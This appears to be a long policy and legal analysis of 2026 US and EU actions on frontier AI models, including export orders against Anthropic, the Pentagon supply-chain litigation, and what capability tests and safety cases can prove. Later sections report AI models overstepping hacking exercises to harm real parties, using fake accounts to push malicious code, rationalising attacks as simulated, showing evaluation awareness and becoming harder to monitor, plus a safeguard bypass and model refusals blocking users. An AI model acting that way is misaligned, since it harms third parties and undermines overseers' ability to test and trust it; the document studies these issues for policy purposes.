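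The Commission calls informal dialogue its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue takes less staff time and may fix problems faster than litigation. It also risks repeating the mistake of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who collected findings and escalated too late. An open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, urged EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about their own models. In November, the AI Office still depended on OpenAI and Anthropic to tell it how many incidents there had been.

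## US national-security orders against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide the same day. The reported reason for the order was that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, not that anyone had used the models in an attack. The department needed only a letter to act, whereas the European Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand better safeguards.

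Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for labelling the company a risk to the military's supply chain in March. The Defense Department objected that Anthropic would not remove its safeguards, while the Commerce Department worried that users could get past them. Both departments were predicting harm and relied on laws that Congress had not written for AI.

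### The June shutdown

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so Americans lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was partway through evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

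| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order sets up voluntary cooperation on new models |
| June 12 | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| June 23 | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| June 26 | A second letter lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
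| July 1 | Both models return |

The second letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the terms and the list at any time. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that both models returned on July 1.

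### The two legal grounds

The letter cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Under that section, several departments are supposed to identify such technologies together, with a chance for the public to comment. Commerce is not known to have put either model through an interagency review before it wrote to Anthropic.

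The second ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations. It lets Commerce tell a company by letter that it needs a licence to export an item when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule does not specify how large the risk must be, and Commerce does not have to show that a foreign spy has tried to use the item. Once Commerce sends the letter, the company has to persuade it to allow the export.

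Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the government keeps the letters private and often follows them with public rules. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is a weak basis for cutting off a programmer in Canada. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to a few nationalities would be easy to evade because a spy can pose as a Canadian. The same risk applies to Americans, whom a spy can impersonate or pay, yet the letter did not restrict them.

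For the same reason, the order did not fit the hospital example well. An American criminal could have used the model to attack an American hospital without anyone breaching the licence requirement. In practice, the order prevented this only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

### The evidence

The government has never publicly described the bypass. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, a US company told senior officials that researchers had got past the safeguards and reached the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Axios names the company as Amazon. The administration says Anthropic did not take the warning seriously.

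Anthropic says it has seen only a narrow technique, which amounts to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws found this way were minor and already public, and Anthropic says other models have the same weakness. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero, and shutting down only Anthropic's models made little sense.

Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has offered nothing specific against its account. The simplicity of the technique is not reassuring in itself, because attackers can make the same request to find and fix flaws that defenders ordinarily make, and a model that fulfils it for everyone cannot easily refuse them. The important question is how serious the flaws were, and the public has only Anthropic's word on that. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but still thinks the models' reported abilities give the finding of unacceptable risk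 some factual support.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a *deemed export*. Users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not a release. In 2016 Commerce wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the department's website. They treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce power over remote access. That suggests Commerce lacked this power, although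 Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The best argument for Commerce is that enough access to a model can transfer some of its abilities through *distillation*, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to the model and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to software, where the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

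The law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposes another theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain the information needed to build a controlled item. This theory fits the danger better, since working attack code is more like a weapon than a chat is. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such item.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

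Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells drafting tools to lawyers, sued on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and they lost access to the models the company's product depends on. The company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers.

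That was close to the only argument available, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. MetLife overturned its designation by showing that regulators had reasoned badly, but a company challenging an export order has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, so the judge had little time to rule and then little left to block. Courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception when the defendant has stopped voluntarily and might start again. Lutnick's claim that he could change the terms at will would help Legion invoke that exception. Even so, the case was poorly suited to deciding whether remote access is an export.

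Anthropic was not a party. It told The Next Web that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer in its position knows the evidence best but has the least reason to sue, because it needs the department's permission to reopen and can get it faster by negotiating. Customers have an injury and do not need the department's goodwill, but they cannot know whether the bypass was serious.

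### Speed, secrecy and review

A letter takes effect at once, while a public rule takes months to write. That speed matters if a foreign intelligence service can use a model to find unknown flaws in American systems, because every day of access may give it more of them. A bypass is also worth keeping secret, because publishing it would teach other people to use it.

The reason for keeping the bypass technique secret does not justify withholding the standard for how easily a bypass must work, and what it must unlock, before Commerce acts. A court can review the technique under seal, but without a written standard the judge has nothing to compare the evidence with, and the department can change its explanation unnoticed. Other developers also cannot tell whether their own models would fail. Just Security made a similar complaint before Bloomberg published the letter, and the published text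 did not resolve it, because it does not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce has identified the technical properties that concern it, it could publish a control on models that have them, using a category reserved for new technologies. Under this approach, Commerce could still write to a single company in an emergency.

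In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the ruling means the government must normally notify a company before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The government can skip these steps only if it shows a particular need for urgency. The same steps could be a fair way to treat AI developers. They could take days rather than months, and they would let a developer correct a mistake about its own model.

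### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The executive order of June 2 was meant to provide a calmer procedure. According to Lawfare, it called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Axios reported that agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities.

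OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In its June 26 announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, the company said it had previewed the models' abilities to officials and was starting with a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks. According to Axios, it also said the government reviews were not sustainable.

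There was no order, so the government did not need a trigger or any evidence, and OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court. The request was voluntary, but the government made it the same month it had shut down a competitor's models. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bills in Congress would give the government an explicit emergency power over AI models.

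### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke a wartime production law to make it supply Claude without the limits.

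Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it. A formal designation followed on March 3, based on a four-page memo dated the day before by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

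Hegseth used two statutes, and different courts review them:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
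| Other options | The Secretary must find less intrusive measures not reasonably available | The same |
| Reviewing court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

### California: no basis for the prediction

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misread the statute.

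The judge tested the prediction against the evidence, which did not support much of it. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down Claude once the military has installed it. A new version replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it. On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second statement a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

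Lin called this an "undisputedly hypothetical risk". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of the company. She found no reason in the record to believe that months of polite negotiation and open disagreement would end in sabotage. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, government lawyers argued in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. That may well be right, but it applies equally to any company that replaces Anthropic.

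The government's own behaviour also counted against it. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had told the court that it feared secret changes whatever the contract said, which weakens any argument that a deal would have removed the danger by ending Anthropic's restrictions.

The department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as not renewing the contract, even though Anthropic had offered to help move the military to another supplier. Lin cancelled the designation and the wider bans but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

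A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force.

### The D.C. Circuit: the prediction had already come true

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

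In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and those limits had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. A dispute over a recent overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

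Both incidents appear less serious in the California record. The refusals the government cited there occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but the company's chief executive then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

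The majority could give the incidents more weight because it read its statute differently. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A supplier can therefore meet the definition without a bad motive. The court wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

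This reading removed most of the need for forecasting because, as in data protection law, the conduct itself was enough. Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its product. The majority instead asked whether Anthropic controls what Claude will do, which the company openly says it does. The only remaining uncertainty was when a refusal might matter.

There is a sound argument for the majority's approach, since a soldier whose software refuses an instruction during an operation is in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. But the majority's reading of the statute covers almost any supplier that enforces its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute was about deliberate, deceptive subversion. On the majority's view, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce such limits poses "not only a risk but a certainty"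 of manipulation. Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The courts also disagreed about whether future versions of Claude made the matter urgent. Lin thought they did not, since the Pentagon decides when to install them. The D.C. Circuit replied that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so Anthropic would be able to reshape Claude with every new version. Lin is more persuasive that the Pentagon could have waited a few weeks to hear Anthropic's side, but the D.C. Circuit is more persuasive that the issue would keep coming up.

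The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of considering less intrusive measures by examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reason is practical, though Lin had noted that Michael did not mention any special problem with subcontractors in his memo. The majority also found any error in the missing notice harmless, because the department sent its reasons on March 19 and considered Anthropic's reply before rejecting it on June 3. By then Hegseth had been defending the decision in court for almost three months, so the reply was unlikely to change his mind. An earlier hearing might have exposed the mistake about remote access before the government had committed itself.

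Neither court asked how probable the harm was. Lin would have required a specific reason to suspect Anthropic. The majority gave the department "more deference" because the question involved national security, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

The majority's reading could subject developers to conflicting government demands. The June order penalised Anthropic because its safeguards could fail, but a safeguard that works can also deny a government customer a function. If a developer added a refusal because the European Commission demanded it, the Pentagon might have grounds to exclude that developer under the majority's definition.

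On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, while the California judgment protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government.

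## What tests and incidents can prove about a dangerous capability

After someone got past the safeguards on two Claude models in June 2026, the Commerce Department saw a threat to national security, while Anthropic saw a minor weakness that other models share. The demonstration alone could not show who was right. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a task relevant to a particular harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Even when a model clearly passes, an authority must still prove most of its case.

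Take the model that took over a simulated hospital network in six attempts out of ten. To justify restricting it, an authority needs evidence on five points:

| What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task in a test | Benchmarks, experts probing the model |
| It could do the task on a real target | Trials on realistic networks, incidents |
| Someone would use it that way, or it would act that way itself | Developers' monitoring data, incidents |
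| Existing defences would not stop it | Attempts to get past safeguards, records of how they performed |
| The harm would exceed what was possible before | Controlled studies of people with and without the model |

Nuclear engineers pioneered this step-by-step method in a 1975 American study of reactor accidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). European officials also use it for consumer products. The engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model.

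The steps also affect one another. The earlier estimate of 0.3 successful hospital attacks a year used the same one-in-ten chance of success for every attacker who got past the safeguards. But those attackers are probably the most skilled. If their chance were three in ten, the estimate would triple to 0.9. Statisticians can include this link in a model, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for it.

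### Success in a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that a computer can check. To test hacking ability, Amazon used quiz questions and forty public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). The scores may overstate the model's ability if it saw the public challenges and their solutions during training. They may also understate it, because Amazon counted only what the model solved in a single response, while a real attacker would let it try again and learn from its errors. Amazon therefore also used studies with human experts, who can notice what a benchmark misses, though other laboratories may find the results of these studies hard to repeat.

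A success rate estimated from a handful of attempts has a wide margin of error. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 31% and 83%. This uncertainty matters if an authority has to estimate the number of attacks, but not if it only has to show that the model *can* take over the network, since one genuine success is enough for that.

A test also stops distinguishing a new model from a less capable predecessor once both solve nearly everything in it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on the hours a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.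 Evaluators therefore have to keep writing longer tasks, which take more work to check.

### From the test to a real target

A good benchmark score may not carry over to a realistic network. *Beyond Automation* (2026) randomly assigned 40 penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to attack a network with or without an AI agent. The agent used a version of DeepSeek, chosen partly because it had done well on a hacking benchmark. When the agent attacked the same network alone with the same testing budget, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine.

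That result covers one model in one setting. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 prove that some stronger models can enter real systems without a human attacker guiding them. An incident is the best evidence on this point because nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic. But a model that gets into one company's systems may fail to get into those of a hospital with better security.

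### Would anyone do it?

No capability test can show how many people would misuse a model. The best evidence is the developer's record of users' requests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for biological weapons. This helps an authority answer the objection that the threat is imaginary. It does not give a rate of misuse, because the company can count only the attempts it notices, and some of those may come from students or novelists. Developers have no such record for models that people download and run themselves.

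A model may also do harm that nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The 21% rate describes a hacking exercise with the safeguards off, and ordinary customers use the model under very different conditions.

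A developer can object that the model took its victims for part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this by recreating the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible for enforcers too, since an attack harms a real victim even if the model believes the victim is simulated.

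### Would existing defences stop it?

An attack has to get past both the developer's safeguards and the target's own security. The simulated hospital had no staff who might notice an intruder, so the laboratory's six successes do not show whether an attack would get past a real hospital's security. An exercise against a real hospital's security team would be more informative, though few hospitals would want to take part.

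Experts can test a developer's safeguards by trying to get around them, but a test shows only how well the safeguards worked that day. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against known types of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. An outside tester who checked the filters while they worked would have reported that they were sound.

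### What the model adds

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Researchers measure it by giving similar people the same task, letting only some use the model, and comparing how well they do. Two biology studies from February 2026 that tested novices this way had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices averaged 28% with the models and 5% without. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

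*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Novices attempted five tasks that together stand in for a technique used to engineer viruses. Half could use AI models, and half had only the internet. The funders, which included an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but did not control it. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, the trial had 153 participants and found no significant difference on its main measure and a modest benefit on intermediate steps.

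The likely explanation is that knowing the answer and carrying out the procedure are different skills. A novice can look up how to grow cells and still kill them. An authority that relied only on the computer study would overestimate the danger from beginners, though its estimate might be right for people who have laboratory skills and lack only the knowledge.

The laboratory trial does not prove that AI adds nothing, either. A small study can miss a real effect, and one of the earlier laboratory trials in the comparison had just eight participants. Trials are also slow, and developers have since replaced the mid-2025 models tested in this one with far more capable ones.

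Researchers also have to decide what to compare the model with. Both studies used the internet as the baseline, but a developer may prefer to use rival models, as Anthropic did in June. If every developer can point to the others, none of them adds any risk by that measure, however dangerous their models are together. The majority in *Ethyl* rejected a similar argument about lead from petrol. Comparison with rivals does matter when an authority restricts only one company.

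### What one positive result is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A laboratory applies the test to 1,000 models, then gives every flagged model a second, independent test that is equally accurate.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |
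| Flagged by one test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged by both tests | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

Most models that fail the first test are harmless, even though the test is fairly accurate, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. An authority that had to show that a flagged model was more likely than not dangerous could do so only after the model failed a second test.

The share of tested models that are dangerous matters as much as the test. If the laboratory examined only the most capable models, and 20% of those were dangerous, a model that tested positive once would have a 67% chance of being dangerous. The EU's computing threshold helps by directing testing towards models that are more likely to be dangerous, but in practice nobody knows what share of them are dangerous.

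A false alarm here is a case in which the model broke into the test network but would not be dangerous in the real world, perhaps because the network was unrealistically weak or the model had memorised the solution.

### Why tests are rarely independent

The jump from 30% to 77% depends on the second test's errors being independent of the first's. If the laboratory runs the same test again, a model that succeeded because the network was too weak will succeed again. A test by another laboratory might add little if it uses the same public challenges or also leaves out the staff who would notice an intruder.

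Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among the models the first test flagged, the second test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. Both tests then flag 36 dangerous models and 57 harmless ones, so a model with two positive results has only a 39% chance of being dangerous, up from 30% after one.

An authority does better to combine different kinds of evidence, because a benchmark, a test on a realistic network and a controlled study with novices can all be wrong, but usually for different reasons.

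### Tests that understate ability

A test in which a model fails to demonstrate a dangerous capability is weaker evidence than one in which it succeeds. A model can fail on purpose, or because the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. In the invented example, a model that appears harmless in the test has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If poor testing cuts the share of dangerous models caught from 80% to 40%, that chance rises to 3.4%, and the test result alone would not show the change.

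A model that suspects it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) may behave differently than it would with customers. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic examined the model's internals for signs that test awareness had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

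It is hard to guess whether a test will make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model may behave better than usual if it reasons that examiners are watching, or worse if it reasons that its victims are simulated, as Mythos 5 often reasoned. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement.

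The possibility that a model suspects it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour. A model that breaks into a simulated hospital has shown that it can, whatever it suspected, but the authority learns much less from one that declines to attack. Testers can look for suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

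### Evidence the developer holds

A developer may not know what is in its own records. Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

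Anthropic published its own mistake, which counts in its favour. But the fourth case came to light because an outsider wanted to see the files, so an authority should not treat a developer's first answer as complete, even if it is honest.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers who do open their records can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper ranks audits on four levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Current audits reach the first level at best. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the methods for that do not exist yet. The European Commission's new access powers solve part of the problem, but its evaluators still have to know which records to ask for.

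### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can also offer a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that its list of possible dangers is sufficient. It rated the overall risk as low.

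This format helps an enforcer because it can challenge each claim. One claim is that serious, widespread misalignment which Anthropic has not discovered is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, each putting the problem only at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Like two positive tests, several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share the same flaw. Two of the four rest on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones, and both assume that the company would have recognised misalignment if it had been there.

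METR, an outside organization, evaluated this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions.

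Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

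The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the proof. In court, the review would not help an authority that had to prove danger, because it does not show that any model is dangerous. It would, however, badly damage the case of a developer that had to prove safety, so the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

With more access, METR became less comfortable on a related question. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data about how far its models speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, models had reached the top of the scale on the company's best tests for this. Such tests can't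 show whether a model has crossed a threshold above that scale.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet verify a safety case on loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, argues that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a company may have trained its models to do well on the published tests of good behaviour. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. Some of that evidence is a trade secret, though, and some, like a working way around a safeguard, would help attackers. A court could read such material in private, but then only the two sides' experts could challenge it.

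In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes more precise claims. It thinks a developer should be able to assert that training did not reward the model for subverting the developer's controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to inside the company, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. The claim that the model never tried is only as reliable as the claim that monitors would have noticed, and AISI's findings suggest that detection is getting harder.

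Any such finding also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because of what its models could not yet do in July. If the task lengths that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models could handle tasks about two and a half times as long by early December as in July.

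## How strong the evidence should be

METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models had probably been low, but found that Anthropic had not proved it. An authority that reads such a review still has to decide whether to leave a model on sale. It may act too late if it waits for proof of danger, and it may keep harmless models off the market if it insists on proof of safety. How much evidence it needs depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

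### A rule for deciding

An authority should restrict a model when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm if the authority does nothing, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of it that the restriction would prevent, and *C* is what the restriction costs everyone it affects. Restricting is worthwhile when *p* is above a break-even level of *C* / (*s* × *H*).

Suppose the authority is considering a 30-day suspension of the model that took over a simulated hospital network. The model has 20 million users, and all the figures here are invented. Attacks on single hospitals hardly affect the result, because the earlier estimate of 0.3 successful attacks a year, at $20 million of damage each, comes to about $500,000 over 30 days. The authority worries more about a criminal group using the model against dozens of hospitals in the same week. It puts the chance of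 such a mass attack in the next 30 days at 0.5% and the harm at $10 billion, including a money value for the lives lost. It expects a suspension to prevent 60% of that harm, since some criminals would manage with another model or without one. Most users would switch to a competitor for the month, so the suspension would cost them an average of $1.20 each, or $24 million in all.

The expected benefit is 0.005 × $10 billion × 0.6, or $30 million, which is more than the cost. The break-even probability is 0.4%. A suspension can therefore be worthwhile even though the attack will almost certainly not happen that month.

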